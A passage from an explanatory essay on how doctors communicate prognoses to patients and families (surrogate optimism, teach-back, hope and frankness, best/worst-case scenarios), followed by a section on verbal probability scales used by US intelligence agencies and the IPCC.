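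Some of the misunderstanding may not have been the surrogates' fault. Only 80% of them reported that anyone had talked to them about the prognosis, so some were guessing at a forecast they had never heard. The doctors gave their estimates to researchers and may have told families something milder, as the Chicago doctors said they would, in which case a surrogate who remembered the forecast perfectly would still count as having misunderstood.

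The surrogates' estimates did contain some information about who would live. If we pick one survivor and one of the 75 patients who died at random, the doctors would have given the survivor the better chance about 83% of the time and the surrogates about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. This test only measures how well people ranked the patients, so a surrogate who ranked them perfectly but added 20 points to every estimate would still get a perfect score.

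Later studies have found the same two causes. *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis* (2021) covered 193 patients with severe brain injuries and found a gap between physicians' and family members' prognoses for 61% of them. *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations* (White, Carson and colleagues, 2019) also found that patients with more optimistic surrogates spent longer on life support at the end of life. We would expect this if optimism affected decisions, though families determined to continue treatment may also convince themselves that the odds are better.

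People with cancer may be less aware that they disagree with their doctors. VITAS's *Patients, Oncologists Hold Mismatched Opinions on Advanced Cancer Survival Prognosis*, a hospice company's summary of a study, reports that 68% of patients disagreed with their cancer specialist about their chance of living two years. Of those patients, 89% did not know they disagreed, and almost all were more optimistic than the specialist.

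### The reasons relatives gave

After the San Francisco surrogates marked the scale, an interviewer showed them their answers and asked about any difference between their own estimate and the one they attributed to the doctor. The researchers interviewed 71 surrogates who were more optimistic than the doctor, and some gave more than one reason for the difference.

The most common reason, given by 34 of them, was a need to stay hopeful. Some wanted to protect themselves from distress, and others thought hope could help the patient. One said, "I almost feel like if I circle 50%, then it may come true." This supports Weinfurt and colleagues' objection, because someone who circles a number to make it come true is not reporting an estimate. On the blog GeriPal, the palliative care doctor Alex Smith similarly said of Zier's study that families can hope for survival while knowing at some level that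 the patient is dying, and a single mark on a scale can't record both.

Another 24 said the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about, such as a strong will to live or a history of recovering from illness. Relatives do know things that doctors don't, and some of the pessimistic surrogates also cited private knowledge, for example that the patient had lost the will to live. But such knowledge should make roughly as many families less hopeful than the doctor as more hopeful. The four-to-one imbalance suggests that many relatives were overrating the patient, much as most people rate themselves above average.

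Nineteen surrogates were more optimistic than the doctor because of their religious beliefs. One thought that God could heal a patient whom the doctor considered beyond saving. Such a surrogate may have understood the doctor perfectly, and better statistics would probably not change their estimate, because they do not think that what happened to past patients determines what will happen to this one.

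A few surrogates raised the odds they were given because they thought doctors are pessimists by nature, while others lowered them because they thought doctors are too optimistic. Some people in Zier's study doubted that doctors can predict survival at all. Zier and colleagues pointed out that such doubt should produce errors in both directions, so it can't explain why the errors were so consistently optimistic.

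Zier and colleagues interviewed 15 people whose answers had been especially optimistic. Seven of them had not realised this, were surprised when the interviewer pointed it out, and could not explain it.

### What a direct answer changes

*Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* (2020) tested whether plainer speech helps. In this online trial, relatives of people with chronic lung disease saw an intensive care doctor give one of several randomly assigned responses to the question "What do you think is most likely to happen?" Relatives who saw the doctor answer indirectly, or turn the conversation to the patient's goals, thought the doctor was more optimistic than did those who saw a direct answer. Both groups were equally confident that they had understood the doctor correctly.

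The direct answer therefore helped relatives understand the doctor's prognosis, but it did much less to make them agree with it. About three-quarters of the relatives remained more optimistic than they thought the doctor was, whichever response they saw.

Vick and colleagues found much the same in 137 recorded meetings between real doctors and surrogates, with surveys just before and after each one. The surrogates' typical error in guessing the doctor's estimate of one-year survival fell from 22 percentage points to 15, but 42% were still wrong by at least 20 points afterwards. The surrogates' own median estimate of survival barely changed, from 90% to 89.5%, while the doctors' median estimate after the meetings was 60%.

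The doctors were no better at judging what the families believed. After the meetings, they misjudged the surrogate's estimate by at least 20 points in 40% of cases, and their typical error was no smaller than before. A doctor who can't tell what a family believes will not notice that the family hasn't taken in the forecast.

Longer efforts to correct patients' beliefs have a mixed record. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (Dong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of 1,780 patients and concluded that most attempts had failed. In one of the more successful attempts, 151 patients with advanced lung cancer received standard care, either alone or with early visits from a palliative care team, which treats symptoms and discusses the illness with patients. After 12 weeks, 22% of those who saw the team thought their cancer was curable, compared with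 40% of the others. But the two groups did not differ in what they thought the treatment was for.

Dong and colleagues concluded that direct discussion works better than handing out booklets and videos. The five studies with clear gains all involved direct discussion, but so did several that failed, and they judged 10 of the 13 studies to be at high risk of bias. When patients in another trial were offered survival statistics, those with pancreatic cancer became more realistic about how long they would live, but those with colorectal cancer seemed to become less realistic.

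### Asking the listener to say it back

Asking listeners whether they understood is the simplest check, but it is not very reliable. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* (2025), 88% of surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse.

Clinicians therefore use a method called teach-back. The doctor explains one point and asks the listener to put it in their own words, making clear that this is to check the explanation, not the listener. If the listener has missed something, the doctor explains it differently and asks again. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that about one in ten patients in her father's condition leave hospital alive, and asks what she will tell her brother tonight. If she says, "That Dad has a chance," the doctor knows that the number didn't get across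 and can go back to it.

Teach-back can only reveal misunderstanding. The daughter might repeat "one in ten" perfectly and still believe that her father's chance is one in two. To find that out, the doctor needs to ask what she herself expects as well. Douglas White's team asked its surrogates both questions, and it recommends that doctors routinely ask families how they see the prognosis before discussing decisions.

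There is little evidence for teach-back in prognosis. None of the 13 studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed tested it on its own. The closest was a pilot trial in which cancer specialists explained the prognosis in simple words and then asked whether the patient understood. The trial found no improvement, but it had only 33 patients, and patients can say yes without having understood. The main argument for teach-back is that the alternatives perform badly, since neither the listener's confidence nor the doctor's impression is a reliable guide to what the listener heard.

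When the second question reveals a disagreement, the doctor is not always right. In *Conflicts on Prognosis Occur Over Half the Time*, White said that talking through the reasons sometimes changes the family's estimate and sometimes changes the doctor's. A daughter who says her father has already recovered from two similar illnesses may be in denial, or she may be telling the doctor something that isn't in his notes.

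## Whether a frank prognosis destroys hope

When doctors give plainer answers, use teach-back or ask what a family expects, they assume that people are better off knowing the prognosis. Many doctors doubt this, much as some people worry that warnings of extinction will only discourage the public. Ideally, researchers would tell a random half of patients their prognosis and withhold it from the rest, but few doctors or patients would agree to that. Researchers have instead surveyed people who did and didn't hear a prognosis, measured hope before and after people received honest information, and run trials of training that encourages doctors to discuss prognosis.

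### The case for holding back

Doctors who avoid giving a frank prognosis usually think they are protecting the patient. Jennifer Mack and colleagues described this view in the opening paragraph of a 2007 study, which the palliative care blog Pallimed reproduced in *Prognostic disclosure & hope; ACP & death* (2007). Doctors and patients both believe that good communication leaves room for hope, however bad the situation. A doctor may therefore see telling the truth and giving hope as conflicting duties, and may avoid the subject, give a rosier forecast or talk about treatment instead.

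There is a reasonable argument for withholding a frank prognosis. A doctor can't take back a forecast once the patient has heard it, and someone with only weeks to live may have few decisions left that it could improve. The forecast may also be wrong, as most were in the Chicago hospice study. A patient who loses heart after hearing "three months" and then lives a year has suffered needlessly.

In some cultures, relatives expect to hear the prognosis first and decide how much the patient should learn. In *Informed consent in cancer clinical care*, health workers at a Ugandan institution agreed that patients have a right to information about their disease, but some withheld or delayed it when they thought a patient was mentally unstable.

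Patients don't always welcome this protection. The cancer survivors interviewed for *‘Only to reconcile with it’* all wanted the truth about their diagnosis and prognosis, though some avoided learning more about the disease. They reported that doctors and relatives often hid the facts. One 51-year-old said that "you can only trust 40% of what doctors say" because doctors feel they have to give hope. Patients who think this way will also discount good news, even when it is true.

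Doctors may not always keep quiet out of kindness. Thomas Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Giving Honest Information to Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintains Hope*, quote the researchers Fallowfield and Jenkins, who suggested that doctors may also do so to protect "their own emotional survival".

Nearly all patients say they want honesty when researchers ask them directly. In *Communicating With Realism and Hope* (2005), Hagerty, Butow and colleagues surveyed 126 people whose cancer had spread, and 98% wanted their doctor to be realistic, to let them ask questions and to treat them as individuals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone would ask for an unrealistic doctor, and 92 of the 218 people invited did not take part.

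The same patients' views on what gives hope are more useful. They most often chose a doctor who offers the most up-to-date treatment (90%) and one who seems to know everything about their cancer (87%). A doctor can do both without changing the forecast. Most patients (82%) thought euphemisms would not help.

Some patients do not want a numerical prognosis. *Patients' Preferences for Information About the Benefits and Risks* describes a study in which people with advanced breast or colorectal cancer were offered real information about their next chemotherapy. Almost all wanted to know about side effects and the chance that the tumour would shrink, but only three-quarters wanted detailed survival figures.

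### Parents and patients who remembered being told

Mack and colleagues surveyed 194 parents of children with cancer in Boston, typically about 100 days after diagnosis. They counted how many elements of a prognosis each parent remembered receiving, such as the likelihood of a cure, a numerical estimate or written information. They also asked parents how often the cancer specialist's way of communicating made them feel hopeful, and nearly half said always. Each additional element a parent remembered was associated with 77% higher odds of reporting this kind of hope.

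For most of these parents, though, the prognosis was fairly good. Doctors gave three-quarters of the children a better than even chance of survival. Among parents whose child had less than a 25% chance of a cure, each element multiplied the odds of hope by six, but this group made up only 11% of the sample, or about 21 people. A result from so few parents could easily differ at another hospital.

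Pallimed also pointed out that the study relied on memory. Parents who like a doctor may remember the conversation as both thorough and hopeful. Similarly, the chemotherapy patients who rated their doctors highest were the most likely to be mistaken about a cure. When Mack and colleagues adjusted for parents' ratings of the communication, each element was still associated with 60% higher odds of hope. A high rating was associated with 6.6 times the odds, so the doctor's manner probably mattered a good deal.

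A later survey of 353 parents, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found that good information was associated with more trust, peace of mind and hope, whether or not the child was likely to be cured. This survey was also observational, so it can't show that the information caused the hope.

Interviewers for an American research project called Coping With Cancer spoke to 590 adults with a much worse outlook, whose cancer had spread and had grown despite chemotherapy. Half of those with a known date of death died within 5.4 months. Of the 590 patients, 71% said they would want a doctor to tell them how long they had left, but only 17.6% (104) remembered a doctor giving an estimate.

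| | Remembered an estimate | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's own estimate of time left (median) | 12 months | 48 months |
| Overestimated by more than five years | 9.5% | 35.5% |
| Described themselves as terminally ill | 60.8% | 28.7% |
| Sadness, adjusted (0 to 10) | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Worry, adjusted (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 7.4 |

(The first two rows cover only patients who were willing to estimate how long they would live, about half of the total.)

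Patients who remembered being told how long they might live were much more realistic than other patients, but still hopeful. The median estimate they remembered was 6 months, and the median they gave for themselves was 12. They were no more likely than other patients to have major depression or an anxiety disorder, and no less likely to report a strong relationship with their doctor.

The result for sadness is less certain. Before any adjustment, patients who remembered an estimate were clearly sadder, by 1.6 points. After the researchers allowed for age, type of cancer, physical condition and other differences, the gap shrank to 0.6 points, which chance could easily explain. But the margin of error implied by the published figures is about 1.2 points either way, so the study can't rule out an effect of almost two points on a ten-point scale. (A note under the paper's table describes 10 as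 the desirable end of the scale, which would make these patients happier than the rest, but the text treats higher scores as sadder.)

Doctors may also have chosen to give estimates to patients who asked for them or seemed able to bear them. If so, those patients might have coped well anyway, and the survey would make frankness look safer than it is.

Unrealistic hope was associated with different choices about care. For each additional year patients expected to live, their odds of having a do-not-resuscitate order were less than half as high, and their odds of preferring life-prolonging treatment over comfort were about 1.5 times as high. Some might have chosen the same care with a more accurate forecast, but they made the choice expecting to live for years, which very few of them did.

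One recent study did find a sign of harm. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*, a 2025 survey of 201 people receiving palliative care in Chile, found more distress and depression among those who knew that their cancer was incurable, even after adjustment for other differences. The survey took place at a single point in time, so we can't tell which came first. Worsening pain, for example, could make a patient depressed and also lead them to realise that the cancer is incurable. The survey also asked only what patients believed, not how they had learned it, and patients may suffer more if they work out the truth alone than if a doctor tells them and stays to talk.

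*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (2026), a review of which approaches work for whom, found little evidence that discussing an uncertain prognosis reduces hope in patients who want to discuss it. The evidence on distress was mixed. The review also noted that patients can be harmed when they discover that a doctor has been hiding something, because they stop trusting what the doctor tells them.

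### Measuring hope before and after

Smith and colleagues measured hope more directly, using the Herth Hope Index, a 12-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 48. Twenty-seven people with incurable cancer completed it before and after they were given printed tables showing the average benefit of their treatment, their chance of survival and their chance of a cure, which was always zero. The average score was 44.2 before and 44.8 after, and no answer changed by more than one step on its four-point scale.

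This study was small, had no control group and reported no later scores, so it can't show how the patients felt a month afterwards. The more important limit is how the patients were selected. Doctors and nurses excluded those they expected to struggle with the information, by their estimate less than a tenth of the patients available. The consent form warned everyone else that the details could be upsetting, and people who didn't want them could decline. One woman still stopped after reading her prognosis because she "wanted to remain positive".

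Smith and colleagues concluded that the fear of taking away hope is no longer a valid reason to withhold a prognosis. Their results support this only for patients who want the information and whose doctors think they can cope with it, because the study excluded other patients by design.

### Training doctors and patients to talk

The VOICE trial randomly assigned 38 American cancer specialists to receive communication training or to carry on as usual. *Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life* (Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues, 2017) reported the results for 265 patients with advanced cancer. The trained doctors spent an hour and three-quarters with actors who played patients and criticised the doctors' technique. Each of their patients spent an hour with a coach, who used a list of suggested questions to help them decide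 what to ask at the next appointment. The patients also received up to three follow-up calls.

The researchers recorded that appointment and scored it without knowing which doctors had received the training. The combined score for communication rose by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderately large effect. This meant about 5.7 more statements in which patients took an active part, 0.6 more responses to the patient's emotions and 1.4 more statements about prognosis and treatment. Only the increase in patients' participation was statistically significant on its own.

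Better conversations did not bring doctors' and patients' estimates much closer together. Both estimated the patient's chance of surviving two years by choosing 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Their answers were at least two steps apart on this scale for 59% of patients in the trained group and 62% in the other group. For the chance of a cure, the figures were 39% and 44%. Both differences could be due to chance. The training also had no detectable effect on quality of life, the relationship between patient and doctor, or how much aggressive treatment patients received in their last month.

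VOICE did not measure hope, so it doesn't test the objection directly. Its results are some reassurance that training of this kind does no great damage to patients' wellbeing or to their trust in the doctor. But an extra 1.4 statements, some of them about treatment, is a small increase in frankness, and a larger one could do more good or more harm.

*Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology* (Bernacki, Paladino and Neville, 2019) describes another randomised trial, with 278 patients, of a programme that encouraged cancer clinicians to talk with patients about their values and goals. The trial found no improvement in its two main outcomes, which were whether patients received care that matched their goals and how peaceful they felt near the end of life. The programme did reduce anxiety. The news service MDedge reported that it also reduced depression, but *Communication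 interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, a review of such research, listed depression among the outcomes that did not improve. The review called the results of both trials "underwhelming", which is fair if the aim was better care. But the reduction in anxiety is the best evidence in this group of studies against the fear that serious conversations upset patients.

Patients may still like frank doctors less. Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, wrote that patients prefer optimistic doctors, citing a randomised trial by Tanco and colleagues. The trial compared patients' perceptions of a doctor's compassion after a more optimistic or a less optimistic message. A doctor who wants patients to like her therefore has a reason to soften the news even if the truth would not harm them.

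These results are hard to combine because the studies measured different things, including a parent's feelings about a conversation, general hopefulness, sadness and quality of life. *A Core Outcome Set to evaluate the impact of prognostication* (2026) sought international agreement on what future studies should measure.

### Asking how much someone wants to know

If most patients want a forecast and some do not, the obvious solution is to ask them, because doctors are not good at guessing. The specialists in *Patients' Preferences for Information About the Benefits and Risks* knew that patients generally wanted a lot of information, but struggled to identify which ones wanted survival figures and which ones didn't want the information offered.

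*Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology* describes a script in which the clinician asks patients how much they want to know. The clinician raises the subject early, before there is a decision to make, asks permission to discuss it, and finds out what the patient already understands. A doctor might continue, "Some people like to know the numbers, and others prefer a general idea or want me to talk to someone in the family. What would suit you?" Among the 13 studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, one of the larger trials included a check of whether patients were ready to discuss their prognosis, and it produced some of the most promising improvements in understanding.

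Respecting a patient's refusal to hear a prognosis is different from softening it. A patient who says "I'd rather not know" knows that the doctor is holding something back and can change her mind, while a patient who hears a rosier forecast doesn't know that anything is missing. If the patient who declined later asks whether she will be well enough to travel next summer, the doctor can ask whether she now wants to talk about the outlook, but shouldn't simply say yes.

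A patient's right not to know the prognosis doesn't remove the need to make decisions, such as whether to start another toxic drug. A patient who doesn't want to hear the odds can name a relative to hear them instead. The right is weaker for surrogates, because a son who refuses to hear his mother's prognosis gives up information she might have wanted him to use.

People's wishes may also differ by subject or change over time. In *Perspectives of Patients With Relapsed and Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, patients valued clear and honest information about treatment, but most were not ready to talk to their clinicians about the future. A few had heard optimistic news early and felt worse when a cure became less likely. One wished the clinicians had waited for all the facts before they "pumped me up with optimism".

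*Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026) argues for giving people with this aggressive brain cancer their prognosis in stages. Staging can be honest if patients know there is more to hear, can ask for it at any time, and hear enough before each decision. But it can also turn into delay. The paper cites a survey of patients with lung and colorectal cancer in which the first discussion of prognosis came roughly a month before death. It also cites an observational study of recorded appointments in which doctors brought up death mostly to persuade patients who were resisting a recommended treatment.

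### Hoping and preparing

A patient can plan for a bad outcome without giving up hope of a good one. "Hope for the best, and prepare for the worst", a 2003 article by the American doctors Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill, gave this approach a title that is now commonly used to describe it. The doctor asks what the patient is hoping for and can honestly share that hope. She then asks what the patient would want in place if things go badly, such as a will, a named decision maker or a visit from a brother who lives abroad.

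*Parents prefer as much information as possible about the prognosis*, a summary of an earlier survey by Mack and colleagues, reports that parents can hope for a cure while preparing for their child's death, but need information to do so. The parents who found the prognosis most upsetting were also more likely to want to know more, so a patient's distress doesn't prove that the doctor should have withheld the prognosis.

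What people hope for can also change. *Hope in Pediatric Palliative Care* (2026), a systematic review, notes that staff worry about taking away a family's hope by calling in a palliative care team. Recent research with adults found that involving such a team did not reduce hope and could help to "recalibrate" it, for instance from hoping for a cure to hoping for time at home.

An accurate prognosis can still do harm if it is delivered bluntly. In *We Were Still Left in the Back Field, Not Knowing* (2025), parents of children with cancer described specialists who showed no empathy, seemed to read from a script or failed to balance truth and hope. One parent recalled hearing almost immediately that there was no cure and that the hospital couldn't do research into one. These parents objected to how the doctors spoke to them, so their complaints are a better argument for training doctors than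 for hiding the prognosis.

In practice, doctors may talk more about hope than about preparing for a bad outcome. Mali, Humphrey and colleagues (2026), in *Language of Hope in Conversations between Pediatric Oncologists, Children with Advanced Cancer*, recorded 132 conversations about 30 children with brain tumours and a poor prognosis. Hope came up in 73 of them (55%), and the doctor raised it first in about two-thirds of those. Talking about hope doesn't necessarily soften the message, but it would if doctors never discussed the prognosis.

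### Best Case/Worst Case

Surgeons at the University of Wisconsin developed a method for always discussing both possibilities. *Best Case/Worst Case* (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version, in which the surgeon tells short stories and draws a diagram by hand to show how each of two treatments might turn out at best, at worst and most likely.

Suppose a frail 85-year-old man can choose between emergency bowel surgery and care that only keeps him comfortable. With surgery, the best case might be three weeks in hospital and then a move to a nursing home, and the worst case might be death in intensive care after several complications. With comfort care, the best case might be a week at home with his family. If his doctor gave him only a figure such as "40% survival", he would not learn about the nursing home, which may be what he cares about most.

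Fritz and colleagues introduced a version for intensive care at eight American trauma centres. Each day the team notes any event that has changed the patient's outlook, then describes the best and worst cases with the current treatment. They mark the best case with a star on a chart and move the star when events make that case better or worse. Staff hang the chart in or near the patient's room and use it to tell the family "here's what we are hoping for" and "here's what we are worried about". Fritz and colleagues estimate that the method reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients.

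Clinicians said that families who watched the best case get worse from day to day were less shocked when they had to make a decision. They also worried that a worsening best case would dishearten families, that the worst case would frighten people who were recovering, and that relatives would treat the best case as a promise and sue. The study included no interviews with families, so it doesn't show whether any of this happened.

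The word "best" also confused some clinicians. They wrote that the best case was for the family to stop treatment and let the patient die in comfort, which was what they thought the family should do. The trainers had to explain that "best case" means the most favourable plausible outcome of the treatment the patient is receiving.

The chart took only one or two minutes per patient, but busy teams skipped it, and a year later seven of the eight centres had stopped using it. Staff at four of those seven still spoke to families in terms of best and worst cases. A trial of the same method with 7,600 participants was still under way in May 2026, according to its public record, *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults*.

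### Three ranges instead of one date

Stories describe what may happen but not how likely it is. The Australian cancer specialist Belinda Kiely and her colleagues developed a method that adds these likelihoods. Stockler and colleagues had already called single-number answers such as "6 months" "as misleading as it is unsympathetic", because survival varies so much between similar patients. They proposed ranges based on simple multiples of the median survival time.

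The doctor first estimates the median survival of similar patients, then multiplies it by a quarter, a half, two and three. The table shows the results for a median of 12 months.

| Scenario | Multiple of the median | Time | Patients expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Less than 0.25 | Less than 3 months | About 10% |
| Most likely | 0.5 to 2 | 6 to 24 months | About 50% |
| Best case | 3 or more | 36 months or longer | About 10% |

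A doctor could say, "If I had 100 patients like you, I'd expect about ten to die within three months and about ten to live three years or more. About half would live between six months and two years." The other 30 or so would live three to six months or two to three years. A patient who hears this has good reason to hope and also to make a will this week.

The example comes from Kiely's own group. The first printed version was missing some words, so it gave the worst case as 36 months or longer. Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024) restored the missing ranges in a *Correction to* the paper.

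The multiples are only approximate. On the exponential curve that Stockler and colleagues found among their patients, 2^(−0.25), or 84%, are still alive after a quarter of the median, so 16% would die within the "worst case" period, not 10%. Stockler and colleagues suggested a sixth of the median, which is two months in this example, and 11% of patients would die within that time. Kiely's group used data from clinical trials, which tend to exclude the sickest people, and this may be why a quarter fitted their data better.

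The rule can fail for newer treatments. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (2024) tested the multiples on groups of patients in trials of drugs for advanced skin cancer. For targeted drugs, a quarter of the median gave an accurate worst case in four of five groups. For immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, it was inaccurate in all ten groups the researchers could check. This is probably because immunotherapy works for years in some patients and hardly at all in others, so the median is a poor guide to how long the patients who die early will live.

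Any error in the median also carries over to the ranges. The 33 specialists, for example, estimated a median of 12 months when the true figure was 9. On the exponential curve, a median of 9 months means that 21% of patients die within three months instead of 16%, and 6% live for three years instead of 12.5%. The doctors would therefore have overstated the chance of the best case by a factor of two, even if they had explained the ranges perfectly.

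### When a best case becomes softening

A doctor who expects a median survival of 12 months softens her forecast if she says only that "some people in your position live for three years or more." The statement is true, but the patient will probably plan for three years, and the doctor knows that about nine in ten such patients will not live that long. She can mention the three years honestly if she also gives the worst case and the most likely range, and says that about one in ten patients reach the best case.

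The best case also has to be plausible. A doctor can nearly always find a patient who recovered against all expectations, so "people have beaten this" may be true even when the chance is one in 10,000. Best Case/Worst Case can allow an implausible best case because its stories need not come with probabilities. A surgeon who gives the best case a 30% chance could draw the same diagram as one who gives it 1%. Even stating the probability may not be enough, since the relatives in Zier's study typically took a 5% chance of survival to mean 15%.

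Talking about uncertainty can serve the same purpose as giving only the best case. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* found that clinicians worried about a loss of hope sometimes bring up uncertainty to encourage false hope. "Nobody can say how long you have" is true of every patient, even one the doctor expects to die this month. "I can't give you a date, but I'd be surprised if you were here at Christmas" also acknowledges the uncertainty, but is far more useful to the patient.

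An honest best case may also become outdated. If a patient has a stroke and can no longer hope to live independently, a doctor who keeps talking about going home is making the prognosis sound better than it is, even though she is only repeating what she said before.

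## Words or numbers: climate reports and intelligence estimates

A doctor can explain a vague phrase when a patient looks puzzled, but people who write reports for governments rarely see their readers. These writers often use verbal probabilities, which are phrases such as "likely" or "serious possibility" used in place of numbers. American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, have both tried to set fixed meanings for such phrases.

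### A "serious possibility" of war

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalled the exchange nearly fourteen years later in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

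Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. He found this more worrying than the State Department's mistake, because the board had issued 28 other estimates and he wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them. The phrase had let people with very different beliefs sign the same sentence, much as the 2023 statement on AI extinction later did. It understated the forecast of the member who believed 80%, and may have exaggerated that of the member who believed 20%.

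Kent thought writers use such phrases when an estimate is difficult but not impossible, because they want to seem to say something definite without being responsible for it. He had similar complaints about "appears", "suggests" and "reportedly".

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands. Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, "even the one with three legs". He and Foster kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility".

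Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it. Kent admitted this was true and gave up on printing his chart in every estimate. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reported a survey of intelligence analysts' vocabulary that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

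### The scales now in use

In 1976 the American Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to a CIA article. Congress acted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which had used confidence levels without explaining them. A 2004 law required intelligence agencies to check whether their analysts properly expressed uncertainty, and the first common standard followed in 2007, according to researchers at the National Intelligence University.

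The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version in *Analytic Standards* (2015). It has seven bands of probability, each with two permitted phrases, such as "likely" and "probable". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), sets out the IPCC's scale, which has seven terms.

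| Phrase | Kent | US agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

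(Kent gave each band as a central figure with a margin, for example 75% "give or take about 12%".)

The IPCC's bands overlap, so an author who is 99.5% sure of something can correctly call it "likely", which softens the finding without breaking any rule. The American bands meet only at their edges, so "likely" also means that the chance is no higher than 80%.

None of the scales works well for a small chance of disaster. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would be "almost certainly not" on Kent's chart and "very unlikely" on the other two. Kent saw a milder version of this problem. He wrote that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "unlikely" will probably make it sound more remote than the writer intends.

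The bands are also too wide at the low end. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Differences that large can determine whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The American scale has no phrase for a risk below 1%.

Even intelligence analysts may not use their agencies' scale much. A writer in The Cipher Brief thought it too cumbersome for the emails and phone calls in which analysts often do their best work. The writer called analysts "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use it, an estimate that doesn't match any of the scale's bands.

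### Likelihood and confidence

Both institutions separate how likely an event is from how much evidence supports the estimate. Someone about to toss a fair coin can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give one of them a 50% chance, but with little confidence. Both people should accept the same bets, but looking up the teams' records could change the football estimate, while research won't change the odds on the coin. A statement of confidence therefore helps a decision maker judge whether to wait for better information.

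The IPCC's confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood, so ODNI forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence, as in "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely". Kent had noticed a similar problem with the phrase "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal-minded reader could multiply them and get 56%, when the writer meant 75%.

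The IPCC generally expects its authors to state a likelihood only when they have high confidence in it. If AI researchers followed that rule, few could give a probability of extinction, because the evidence is limited and they disagree. But Mastrandrea and colleagues, who wrote the IPCC's guidance, also encourage authors to report on unlikely outcomes with very large consequences, and to use numbers where they can. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A forecaster can follow both pieces of advice by giving a number and saying that the evidence for it is weak.

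*Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that the panel has not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, despite complaints that report authors apply it inconsistently. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the panel's likelihoods are not probabilities in either of the usual senses, because report authors calculate them with incompatible kinds of statistics. In his view, they show only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. If he is right, officials should hesitate to use them to calculate a policy's expected savings.

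### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and marked the probability they thought its authors intended. Some saw only the words, others could click a button to see the official definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table combines the first two groups, whose sentences contained no numbers.

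| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer without numbers in the text | Median answer with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and the shift was much larger for "very unlikely" than for "very likely". When the text gave no numbers, the median answer for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". Readers also differed widely, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

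Printing the numbers helped, but less than one might expect. The share of answers outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. At least half the readers still put "very unlikely" at 17% or more, although the sentence they were reading defined it as 10% or less. Letting readers click a button to see the definitions helped less. The volunteers also marked the lowest and highest probabilities each phrase could mean, and only 13.5% of those ranges fell wholly within the official ones, compared with 6% when readers had no definitions. Kent's chart at the back of each estimate would probably not have helped much either.

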